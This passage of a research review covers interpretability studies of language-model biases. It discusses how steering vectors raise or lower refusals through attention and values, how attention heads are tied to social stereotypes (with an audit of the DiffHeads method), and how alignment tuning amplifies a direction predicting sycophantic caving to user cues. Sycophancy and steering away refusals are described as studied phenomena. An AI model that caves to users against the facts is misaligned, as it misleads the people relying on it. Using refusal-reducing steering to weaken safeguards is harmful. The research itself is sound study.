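$$a_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot x_j) \;+\; \alpha \Big(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\, W_{OV}(\gamma \odot s)$$

The last factor, $W_{OV}(\gamma \odot s)$, is the steering value vector. The attention pattern can change its length slightly, because $r_j$ varies between positions, but not its direction, which is the same for every prompt and token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives the same result without normalisation. In its experiments, a steering vector for reasoning worked just as well when inserted after the attention step, so its effect didn't depend on that layer's attention.

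Cheng and colleagues then blocked each route separately. To freeze attention, they ran the model without steering before each new token, recorded the attention weights in every layer, and used them in the steered run. They froze the values in the same way. In other tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values (the steering value vector) or only its direct contribution to the MLPs' inputs.

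| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 64% |
| Steering value vectors only | 47% |
| Direct contribution to MLPs | 45% |

The averages cover all three models, in tests where steering should increase refusals and tests where it should reduce them. Because the routes overlap, the losses add up to more than 100%. Freezing attention removed at most 15% of the effect in any test. The other three interventions each removed at least 17%, and usually much more.

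The 8.83% figure may be too low for long replies. Both runs used the text the steered model had written so far, so once a reply began with a refusal, even the unsteered model's attention would reflect that refusal. The experiment is therefore more informative about how steering starts a refusal than about how the model continues it.

Steering value vectors can also help to interpret a direction. When the researchers applied the logit lens to a learned vector for Gemma, the highest-ranked tokens were mostly meaningless. After passing through head 1 of layer 16, the same vector gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The researchers picked the displayed words from the top 20, but the full list for this head is similar. Another head seemed to write the opposite concept, and words related to harm appeared only when the researchers flipped the sign of its output. This is a simple way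 to see which heads turn a direction into concepts related to the behaviour, but it leaves out the MLPs' effects.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of finding a refusal vector in Gemma and Llama. The first used the difference of means. The second trained a vector to make a desired reply more likely, and the third trained one to make the desired reply more likely than an undesired one. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

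Using a refined form of attribution patching, they ranked the connections between components by how much of the steering effect passed through each one. A circuit containing about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. When the circuits for any two vectors were compared, at least about 90% of the smaller circuit's connections also appeared in the larger one. The circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

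A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two directions act through different heads. But even 0.10 is more than five times the typical cosine between random vectors in the 3,072-dimensional activation space of Llama 3.2 3B. The three vectors were also added at the same layer and were meant to change the same behaviour. Without a vector for an unrelated behaviour, it's unclear how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal and how much would carry the effect of any effective vector added at that layer.

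### Why adding a vector everywhere has little effect through keys

Part of the result for attention follows from the softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector k to every key shifts all the scores for a query q by the same amount, q·k. If scores of 2 and 1 become 5 and 4, the weights are still 0.73 and 0.27. *DISCO* (2025) proves that steering the keys this way leaves attention unchanged. In models that encode position by rotating keys, the shifts don't cancel exactly if the vector is added before the rotation.

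Adding a vector to the queries, by contrast, changes the score of position j by the dot product of that vector with $k_j$, which varies between positions. A vector added to the residual stream enters the queries, keys and values, so it can still redirect attention through the queries. The small loss in the freezing experiment is therefore an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the algebra.

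In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) show that steering a head's queries directly can disrupt its attention. They defined a head's focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30 tokens. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones, and stronger steering moved more of it.

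In Llama-3.1-8B, steering every head's queries reduced average performance on four tests of general ability from 60% to 27%. In one example, the steered model wrote that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the prompt included it. For the 20% of heads most at risk, Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the steering vector that best separate focus tokens' keys from other tokens' keys. Average performance recovered to 55%, and the target behaviour stayed almost as strong. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the corrected method found hidden facts 88% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary query steering and 98% without steering.

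The correction worked because it was selective. Preventing steering from changing attention at all also removed most of the intended effect. This is almost inevitable for query steering, which can act only through attention, so it doesn't contradict the results for refusal. The researchers leave steering in the residual stream to future work. Still, their results make disrupted attention a possible cause of damage to check for in any steering experiment, since a biased judge's scores might also change because it no longer attends properly to the answer.

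### Competing attention pathways in tool choice

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, studied a bias in how models use tools (external functions they can call). In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The request still contains both of the tool's inputs, a game title and a region. The researchers call this match "structural alignment", where "alignment" refers only to form.

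When requests were paired with random tools, five models called the useless tool at most 0.16% of the time. This rose to between 11% and 42% when details in the request matched the tool's inputs, and to as much as 90% with four more matching inputs. In Qwen3-8B, replacing one input so that the request no longer fitted the tool reduced the errors by 58%. These results make it unlikely that the errors simply came from a general tendency to call tools too often.

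The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how each attention weight affected the choice between calling the tool and declining. They compared these estimates with those for requests where the tool was suitable, or where its inputs no longer matched. The comparison identified two groups of attention weights, a semantic pathway that favoured declining when the tool had the wrong purpose and a structural pathway that favoured calling it when the inputs matched. When Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call, the structural pathway was stronger and the semantic one weaker.

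Scaling up the semantic weights and scaling down the structural weights reduced unnecessary calls by an average of 46 percentage points on new tools. Telling the models to decline unsuitable tools reduced these calls by 11 points. General tool use changed little, though Qwen3-8B's accuracy on tasks that needed a single tool fell from 71% to 67%.

These results show that the decision depends on information passing through the selected connections, but not that matching inputs redirect attention. A connection can also become more influential when the values it carries change. The estimates depend on those values too, and rescaling a weight, as in ATLAS, affects everything the head copies. Patching the attention weights and the values separately between matching and non-matching tools would distinguish a change in attention from a change in values.

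### Why persuasion and steering give different results

Restoring a decision head's attention recovered 70–89% as much of the correct answer's probability as restoring its whole output, while freezing all attention reduced the effect of refusal steering by only 8.83%. The two figures measure different things, because Sun and colleagues changed one head at the last token, whereas Cheng and colleagues changed every head at every token. Persuasion also relies on earlier heads copying information from the passage to the options, which changes the keys that the decision heads read. Freezing the values of those early heads would probably prevent persuasion too, so a single signal can alternate between affecting what heads copy and where they attend.

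This may not explain the whole difference. Two further explanations seem plausible, though both are inferences that nobody has yet tested directly.

One possible explanation is that the kind of decision matters. In a multiple-choice question, every possible answer is already in the prompt, so a head can change the outcome by attending to a different option. Refusal is a general disposition, and an ordinary request contains no "refuse" option to copy. The model has to produce that content itself, and a vector can help by changing values and MLP inputs. This explanation would also fit the opinion heads, which seem to carry a reference to the user's chosen option.

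The other explanation is that the source of the signal matters. Persuasive text redirects attention because it changes some options' tokens more than others. A steering vector is the same at every token, so its effect through the keys largely cancels. The reasoning vector that worked after the attention step also fits this explanation. However, uniformity can't be the full reason, because the query steering experiments show that a uniform vector can redirect attention strongly.

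The existing studies can't separate these explanations, because one combines natural text with a choice among options and the other combines an added vector with a general disposition. The missing combinations would help. For steering with options, a researcher could take the difference of means between persuasive and neutral prompts, add it at every token of a neutral prompt, and check that it changes the answer. For natural text with a disposition, the researcher could use pairs of equally long requests that differ in one word, where the model refuses only one. Freezing attention and values separately in the same model should then give these results:

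| Signal and decision | Main route if the decision matters | Main route if the source matters |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text, choice among options | Attention | Attention |
| Added vector, choice among options | Attention | Values |
| Ordinary wording, refusal | Values | Attention |
| Added vector, refusal | Values | Values |

The results in the two middle rows would show which explanation is right, or that both contribute. If the added vector acts mainly through the heads' values in the multiple-choice task, the researcher could add it only at the promoted option's tokens. If it then acted mainly by changing where the heads attend, that would show that adding it evenly across the prompt had kept it from redirecting them.

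## Whether head scores measure social bias

A social stereotype lies in how the model connects a word like "nurse" with a word like "she". Researchers can't test for it as they can in the helium question, by removing the user's opinion and checking the answer against a known fact. They have to choose a measure of the connection and then score each head by its effect on that measure. Researchers have used several such scores to find heads whose removal lowers measured bias. It is less clear whether the scores measure stereotyping or something that accompanies it, such as the gender of a pronoun or the wording of the prompt.

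### Causal mediation of gender bias

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method from medical statistics. A drug can affect a patient directly, but it can also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator, which corresponds to the aspirin, is an attention head or neuron.

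In the paper's worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To study heads, they used sentences from WinoBias, a set of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suits the nurse and "was screaming" suits the farmer. Let y be the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". If the model associates nurses with women, changing "she" to "he" should raise y. The indirect effect of head h is

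$$\text{NIE}_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(\text{she},\ A_h \text{ from the "he" run})}{y(\text{she})} - 1\right]$$

The prompt still contains "she", but the head uses the attention weights $A_h$ that it had when the prompt contained "he".

In GPT-2 Small, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads chosen came from layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12 layers. A model with random weights showed no such concentration. The heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, which indicates that they worked mostly independently.

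This is good evidence that gender influences the continuation through a few heads, but it doesn't show what those heads do. Of the three with the largest effects, one attended to the stereotypical person, one to the words after that person, and one to the other person. Earlier work had linked one of them to working out whom a pronoun refers to, which a model also has to do in sentences without stereotypes. When Vig and colleagues examined neurons instead of heads, the largest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer. The vector for "nurse" may therefore already contain the association with women, and the heads may only use it to resolve the pronoun.

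### A gradient score for every head

Yang and colleagues scored heads by their effect on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as stereotypically female and male traits, lie to female and male words in the model's final layer. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, set to 1, and calculated

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\,|\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}$$

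A positive score means that slightly weakening the head would weaken the association. In BERT, 45 of 144 heads had positive scores, but most scores were close to zero.

The researchers checked the scores by swapping the social group named in 500 sentences from a Reddit community. In one example, a high-scoring head gave "women" a normalised attention weight of 0.0167 when it processed "emotional". The weight fell to 0.0073 when "men" replaced "women". On average, heads with positive scores attended significantly more to the original group than to its replacement, while the other heads showed no significant difference.

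They also masked heads by setting their outputs to zero. The last column measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Heads masked in BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three with the lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |

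The ranking works in both directions, but the reduction is only about 10%, and masking 42 more heads only makes predictions worse. The test is also partly circular, because the score is the derivative of the quantity the test measures. Yang and colleagues recognised this and repeated the masking with a measure based on the probabilities of "she" and "he". Masking the top ten heads reduced the association of gender with maths and arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but hardly changed the results for careers and family (1.39 both times) or science and arts (0.97 and 0.99). The heads therefore affect more than SEAT, but they don't affect every gender stereotype.

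### Context influence, minimal pairs and probes

Later methods score heads in other ways. Hossain, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inclusive Language Models*, used questions from the social-bias benchmark BBQ. In one, a user is frustrated with both a grandfather and a daughter, and the model has to say who probably has an okay memory. The fair answer is "unknown". Their context influence score compares the probability of each option o with and without the passage c:

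$$\text{CI} = \sum_o P(o \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{P(o \mid c, q)}{P(o \mid q)}$$

They then correlated this score with each head's largest attention weight. When they shrank the query, key and value matrices of the most strongly correlated heads in Llama 3.2 3B, the share of biased answers on BBQ fell from 0.68 to 0.48. Further training on balanced examples lowered it to 0.40, while the same training without shrinking the matrices gave 0.54.

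The intervention worked, but the formula doesn't measure bias. If the options' probabilities add up to one, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the passage changes the answer probabilities, regardless of which option gains. Suppose each of the three options has a probability of 1/3 without the passage. The score is 0.46 whether the passage raises "unknown" or "my daughter" to 0.8, with 0.1 left for each of the other options. Hossain and colleagues limited their search for heads to answers already classed as biased, but that class includes every wrong answer, even one that goes against the stereotype. The attention measure is also uninformative if it uses the full attention pattern, because the first token in these models can attend only to itself, so the largest weight is always 1. The reported correlations must come from a version that leaves out at least that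 token.

*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) scores heads using minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the words of interest. Each WinoBias sentence appears once with "he" and once with "she". The score measures how strongly the pronoun's probability depends on a head's attention weights, averaged over both versions. Because the score is an average and not a difference, a head that helps to predict "he" and "she" equally well also gets a high score.

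The more useful part of this work is what Jahan did with the heads after selecting them. For each of the top 20 heads, Jahan took the differences between its outputs on the two versions, found the four directions that best described those differences, and removed only those directions. The table compares this with masking the 20 heads with the largest average gradients. The gap is the average difference between the two pronouns' probabilities, in percentage points.

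| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads masked | Gap, directions removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity, heads masked | Perplexity, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |

Removing a few directions clearly does less damage than removing whole heads, but a smaller gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" doesn't have to mean less bias. If "he" has a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.10, the gap is 40 points. Damage that cuts both to a fifth leaves 0.10 and 0.02, a gap of 8 points, although "he" is still five times as likely. General perplexity would barely change, because pronouns are a small part of most text. On the separate StereoSet benchmark, where 50 means no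 preference for stereotypes, removing the directions raised GPT-2's score from 60.2 to 61.7, slightly further from neutral. Jahan used the same dataset to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and makes no causal claim about bias.

Probes that decode stereotypes from attention heads are also an unreliable measure of social bias. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained probes to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the outputs of all attention heads. The probes reached about 73% accuracy in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the coordinates in the head outputs reduced the probes' accuracy to chance. But zeroing the top-ranked coordinates in the models changed the StereoSet scores only from 58.2 to 57.7 in Llama and from 56.0 to 55.9 in GPT-2. A probe on GPT-2's token embeddings, which no attention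 head has processed, also reached 73%. Many StereoSet pairs differ in a single word, such as "dirty" and "clean", so a probe can do well by recognising negative words.

*BiasGym* (2025) describes injecting a known bias into a model before searching for the attention heads associated with it. This found better heads to mask than searching the original model did, and the researcher at least knows the source of the bias.

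### DiffHeads

The methods so far score fixed sentences or answer options. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) scored answers that the model writes freely. They collected 2,516 forced-choice questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and asked each one twice, once demanding a direct answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another language model labelled the answers fair or unfair, counting refusals as fair. All eight models were much less fair when answering directly.

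Their method, DiffHeads, gives each head a score on each answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\big(W_{O,h}\, z_{r,h}\big)\cdot \bar{v}_{\text{ref}}\Big]_+^2$$

R is the set of token positions in the answer, $W_{O,h}\,z_{r,h}$ is the head's output at position r, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The reference vector $\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the first few tokens of the same answer. The method then masks heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

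$\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}$ represents how a particular answer begins, so it changes from one answer to the next. It isn't a direction for stereotyping, although the score resembles the projections used elsewhere to trace a bias. A head can score highly just by continuing to write whatever the answer opened with. Only the comparison between fair and unfair answers connects the score to bias.

The results were nonetheless large. The table gives the percentage of unfair direct answers.

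| Setting | Original | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

Han and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as minimal, although Llama's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics. In a preliminary experiment, masking supposedly unfair heads in Qwen's last layer changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points for direct answers and 60 for step-by-step ones. They plotted only the size of the change but described it as an increase, whereas masking those heads should lower the rate if they generate the bias.

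### An audit that first blamed answer length

Alam repeated the DiffHeads procedure on the same two models and replicated the difference between direct and step-by-step prompts, but not the explanation in terms of attention heads.

Alam first suspected that the head scores reflected answer length, because choosing a group takes a few words while declining to choose usually takes a sentence or more. Alam therefore scored the heads again from the same data, comparing long answers with short ones and ignoring the fairness labels. Across all heads, these length scores correlated with the fairness scores at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of the ten heads with the highest fairness scores in Qwen were among the ten most associated with short answers. Scores from separate halves of the data agreed closely, and the agreement vanished after Alam shuffled the labels, so the scores were not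 noise. Four further correlational checks also suggested that the fairness scores reflected length.

Alam then ran an experiment that could separate length from fairness, using the same ten heads and 60 questions but adding two prompts. One asked the model to choose and then explain in detail, which produced long unfair answers, and the other asked for one short sentence, which produced short fair ones. Across all four prompts combined, the heads' score had a correlation of −0.758 with length. This seemed to confirm the suspicion, but analyzing each prompt separately gave a different result.

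| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step by step | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Length explained only 1% of the variation in the last row, but those answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so even a score that depended on length would correlate weakly with it. Alam regards this row as decisive, but two other results are more convincing. The heads still distinguished fair from unfair answers when length was nearly constant. After accounting for the other variables, the score was also high for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) but low for those in between (about 165), a pattern that a score tracking length could not produce.

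The prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the score, while length and label together explained 52%. All three combined explained 78%. The score therefore depends mostly on which prompt the model received, but within each prompt it also varies with something associated with the fairness label.

The head scores might measure whether an answer names a group rather than whether it is fair. In 59 of the 60 one-sentence answers, the fair or unfair label matched whether the answer named a group, giving a phi coefficient (a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) of 0.95. Part of this match is true by definition, since Alam's labelling rule calls an answer unfair only if it names a group. The rest arises because 12 of the 13 fair answers named no group, typically saying that gender doesn't determine the trait.

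### What happened when the heads were removed

Alam next masked the selected heads on 80 new questions. The original paper leaves the reference vector open to interpretation, so Alam ran one version with the vector from the final layer and another with the vector from the same layer as the head. As a control, Alam also masked the opposite set, heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Each cell below gives the number of unfair answers that became fair, followed by the number of fair answers that became unfair.

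| Model and reference vector | Heads selected for unfair answers | Heads selected for fair answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 |
| Qwen, same layer | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| Llama, same layer | 3 / 11 | 0 / 13 |
| Llama, final layer | Excluded | 0 / 16 |

Masking the supposed bias heads never made the models fairer overall, but masking the opposite set consistently made them refuse less. Alam concludes that the procedure can detect a causal effect at this scale, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the failure to reduce bias. In the second row, masking either set weakened refusals about equally, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the score separates bias from refusal.

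Alam drew ten random sets of heads for each model, matched by layer to the selected heads. Qwen's unfairness rate, originally 0.762, ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 across these sets. One set eliminated all 19 of Qwen's refusals, and another raised them to 27. A single random baseline, like the one in the DiffHeads study, could therefore make almost any method look good or bad. The wide range also weakens the positive control, the opposite set. In Qwen, several random sets did what the opposite set did, turning fair answers unfair and no unfair answers fair. The opposite set fell outside the random range only in Llama. The control shows that the experiment can detect lost refusals, but in Qwen it doesn't show that the score finds the heads responsible better than chance.

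Masking heads can also appear to reduce bias because it damages the model's answers. In the excluded cell, masking the selected heads in Llama seemed to lower the unfairness rate from 0.708 to 0.582, the only apparent improvement among the selected sets. But 25 of the 80 answers were too broken or unclear to classify, and the rate of 0.582 came from the 32 unfair answers among the remaining 55. Had Alam counted the unclassifiable answers as "not unfair", the rate would have been 32 out of 80, or 0.40, and the apparent improvement would have been larger. In an earlier test, masking a random set of heads appeared to remove 19 unfair answers, but 14 of the 19 contained obvious faults such as "People from the the north". The judge in the DiffHeads study had to output either "Fair" or "Unfair", so it had no category for such text.

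Changing the prompt had far more effect than removing heads. In one test, the share of unfair answers fell from 97% to 18% when the questions no longer came with a persona for the model to play. So the heads that DiffHeads compares may partly reflect how well the model plays the persona.

### The non-identifiability argument

A quantity is non-identifiable if the available data fit several different values or interpretations equally well. Alam argues that this is true of head scores for social bias. Written out as premises, the argument is:

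1. The method scores each head on answers labelled unfair and on answers labelled fair, and attributes the difference to bias.
2. Such a difference can come from any property that differs between the two groups of answers.
3. Unfair answers also tend to come from different prompts, to be shorter and to name a group. Within a single prompt, the label and the naming of a group almost always coincide.
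4. If two properties always coincide, no analysis of the recorded answers can tell which of them a head responds to.
5. None of the existing methods runs an experiment that would separate them.
6. Therefore the scores do not establish that the heads carry bias.

The first two premises describe the method, and the fourth is a matter of logic. The third is the weakest because Alam measured the coincidence of label and name only for one-sentence answers, where a refusal has little room to name anyone. Longer refusals often name groups. One in Alam's data begins "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people". With enough answers of this kind, a researcher could separate the label from the name without a new experiment.

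One could also argue that a head that makes the model name a group is a cause of bias and not a confound, because naming either group in a forced choice between men and women is itself unfair. This argument is enough for someone who only wants fewer stereotyped answers, but it doesn't show that the head stores a stereotype, because the same head might name groups in fair answers. Questions such as "Who lives longer on average, men or women?", where naming a group is correct, would test this. If the head scored as highly on them, its role would be to choose between the options. Nobody seems to have run this test.

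Minimal pairs remove the problem of length, because both versions are equally long, but they bring a similar problem of their own. If a pair differs only in "he" and "she", the difference in a head's output may represent the gender of the pronoun, which is not a bias. Alam extends the fifth premise to these methods for that reason. The extension is too broad for designs that also vary the occupation. A researcher could score each head s by an interaction:

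$$I_h = \big[s(\text{nurse, she}) - s(\text{nurse, he})\big] - \big[s(\text{engineer, she}) - s(\text{engineer, he})\big]$$

A head that writes 1 more for "she" than for "he" after every occupation gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a head that does so only after "nurse" gets 1. The mediation study comes closer to this measure than the gradient scores because its outcome depends on which person the model links to the pronoun, not only on the pronoun.

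### How far the audit reaches

The audit used 60 questions to select heads, while the original used 2,516. It tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both quantised to 4 bits, which saves memory by storing weights at lower precision. A single author wrote the labelling rule and judged its accuracy, which was 87% on a sample of 120 answers. The ranking of heads is probably not an arbitrary result of the small sample, because the halves of the data agreed closely, but more varied questions could still produce a different ranking.

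The description of the original method also omits the number of heads to select, and its equation for the selected set doesn't match its figure. Alam chose the top 20 in each ranking, which left ten heads after removing the overlap. The two readings of the reference vector shared only two of those ten heads in Qwen, so a third reading could select different ones again. The audit shows that reasonable attempts to follow the published description fail, but it can't show that the original code would fail too.

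Random variation does not readily explain the original result either. Han and colleagues lowered Llama's unfairness rate by 29 percentage points, while none of Alam's usable random sets lowered it by more than 11. Broken text, a different judge or a different choice of heads could explain the discrepancy, and publishing the masked models' answers would help to show which. Until then, the causal role of the DiffHeads heads remains unresolved, but the audit gives good reason to doubt that the score measures bias specifically.

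### Controls for a score based on a direction

Projecting head outputs onto a difference of means carries the same risk. If a sycophancy direction partly encodes apologies, for example, heads that write apologies will score highly. The audit suggests six controls:

- Recalculate the head scores after regrouping the same examples by length, prompt or a particular word. A high correlation with the original scores is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Alam's figure of −0.950 pointed to the wrong one.
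- Create the missing combinations, such as sycophantic answers without apologies and apologies without sycophancy, and keep the selected heads fixed. Chen and colleagues' swapped answer letters served this purpose for the opinion heads.
- Compare the selected heads with many random sets from the same layers, and report the whole range. Ten sets are a minimum. If the selected heads beat all ten, the probability of that happening by chance is still 1 in 11, or 9%. Reaching 5% takes 19 sets. Haseeb and Tahir's heads for emergent misalignment beat ten out of ten in each of three models, which is stronger than one such result alone.
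- Apply the same selection to the opposite label. If both sets have the same effect when masked, the score isn't separating the two behaviours.
- Measure the result with something other than the label or metric that selected the heads, as Yang and colleagues did with pronoun probabilities.
- Count broken and unclassifiable answers separately, on the same questions used to measure bias. A model can keep most of its score on a mathematics test and still produce nonsense when asked to compare two groups of people.

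## What alignment tuning changes, and whether biases share a direction

Most of the directions and heads described so far come from tuned models. They show how a bias works in those models but not whether tuning introduced it. To find out, researchers compare a tuned model with its base model.

### Four possible effects of tuning

If a direction in a tuned model's activations predicts when the model will give in to a user, tuning may have created this signal, amplified a weak one, or connected an existing one to the output. Tuning can also mask a bias, so that the signal remains but no longer changes what the model writes.

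| Effect of tuning | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Create | No signal, no bias | Signal and bias |
| Amplify | Weak signal along the same direction, weak bias | Stronger signal, stronger bias |
| Connect | Clear signal, but steering along it changes little | Similar signal, and steering works |
| Mask | Clear signal, and steering works | Similar signal, but steering changes little |

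Behaviour alone can't distinguish the first three effects, because the tuned model is more biased in all three. Probing the base model helps separate creation from the others, and identifying a new or broken connection requires steering both models. Tuning may also rotate a direction, in which case a vector fitted to the tuned model would miss the base model's version of the signal.

### Directions for seven cues

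Gupta and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, using base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They tested seven cues, which were a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, an irrelevant fact, a fabricated earlier answer and three kinds of misleading worked examples. In one kind, every question ending in "squares" has the same answer letter. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

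For each cue and question set, the researchers computed the difference in mean last-token activations between prompts where the model followed the cue and prompts where it did not. They joined the differences from every layer into one direction vector. For the six cues with four question sets each, they averaged the directions from three sets and tested the result on the fourth. The averaged directions beat random directions in all 116 tests, with an average AUROC ranging from 0.69 in Mistral to 0.82 in Qwen.

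Single-layer directions worked best 55% to 74% of the way through the network. In Llama, performance peaked at layer 17, about where the answer became readable in Chen and colleagues' study, so the direction may partly encode the decision itself. Balancing the letters in both groups changed the average AUROC by at most 0.041, so the direction doesn't simply encode a particular letter.

The researchers then subtracted the direction from the last token's state in every layer. For each model they chose the strength that corrected the most caved answers while preserving at least 90% of the resisted ones.

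| Tuned model | Caved answers corrected | Resisted answers preserved | Effect relative to a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4.3 times |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% | 9.9 times |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% | 13 times |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% | 8.9 times |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% | 31 times |

Random directions corrected less than 5% in every model, so the effect is specific to the direction. The intervention is a modest repair. Mistral caved on 5,626 prompts and resisted on 5,664. If the averages held for all of these prompts, the intervention would correct about 740 answers and spoil about 540. Gupta and colleagues also mention a pilot in which the models reasoned before answering, where the directions were much weaker and largely perpendicular to those for immediate answers.

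### Probing a base model with borrowed labels

Four of the five base models almost never caved to the cue. The table includes only prompts that the model answered correctly without the cue and where, with the cue, it either caved or kept its answer.

| Family | Base model caved | Tuned model caved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
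| Mistral | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Eleven examples are too few to estimate a direction, so Gupta and colleagues used labels from the tuned model. They recorded which prompts made the tuned model give in to the cue, ran the base model on the same prompts, and fitted a direction to the base model's activations using those labels. To account for the possibility that this direction only detected difficult questions, they repeated the procedure without the cue and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the original.

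In the base models, the directions beat random ones by 0.01 to 0.09 in four families and did worse by 0.03 in Qwen. In the tuned models, they beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold and reorients it. But they subtracted the effect of difficulty only for the base models, so the two sets of figures aren't quite comparable. Outside Qwen, the cosine between the base and tuned directions was only 0.04 to 0.10. If tuning had amplified an existing signal, the directions should be much more similar, so the result fits better with tuning having created the signal or rotated it substantially.

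The Qwen result casts doubt on the method. Qwen's base model gave in on more than half of the usable prompts, yet the labels borrowed from the tuned model revealed no signal specific to the cue. One likely reason is that the labels identify prompts that sway the tuned model, while different prompts may sway the base model. If the method can miss a bias this large, finding little bias in the other four base models is only weak evidence that they have little.

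Something other than resistance could also explain the low counts. With the user's suggestion on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama's base model yielded 159 usable prompts and its tuned model 971. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used a different format and found the two almost equally accurate on MMLU, at 64% and 67%. The base model's answers in the first study evidently did not reflect most of its knowledge. A model that always answered "A" would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never give in to the user's suggestion. Qwen's base model, the one that did give in, had by far the most usable prompts of the five.

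Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen's results. Its developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, so the base model may have learned to behave like a tuned one. Their comparison can't test this explanation.

### Whether tuning only makes models follow instructions

Tuning might simply make a model more responsive to instructions, and "I think the answer is C" might work as an instruction. Only one of the seven cues has that form, so if this explanation is right, the change from base to tuned should be largest for that cue.

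| Cue | AUROC, base | AUROC, base, cue removed | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

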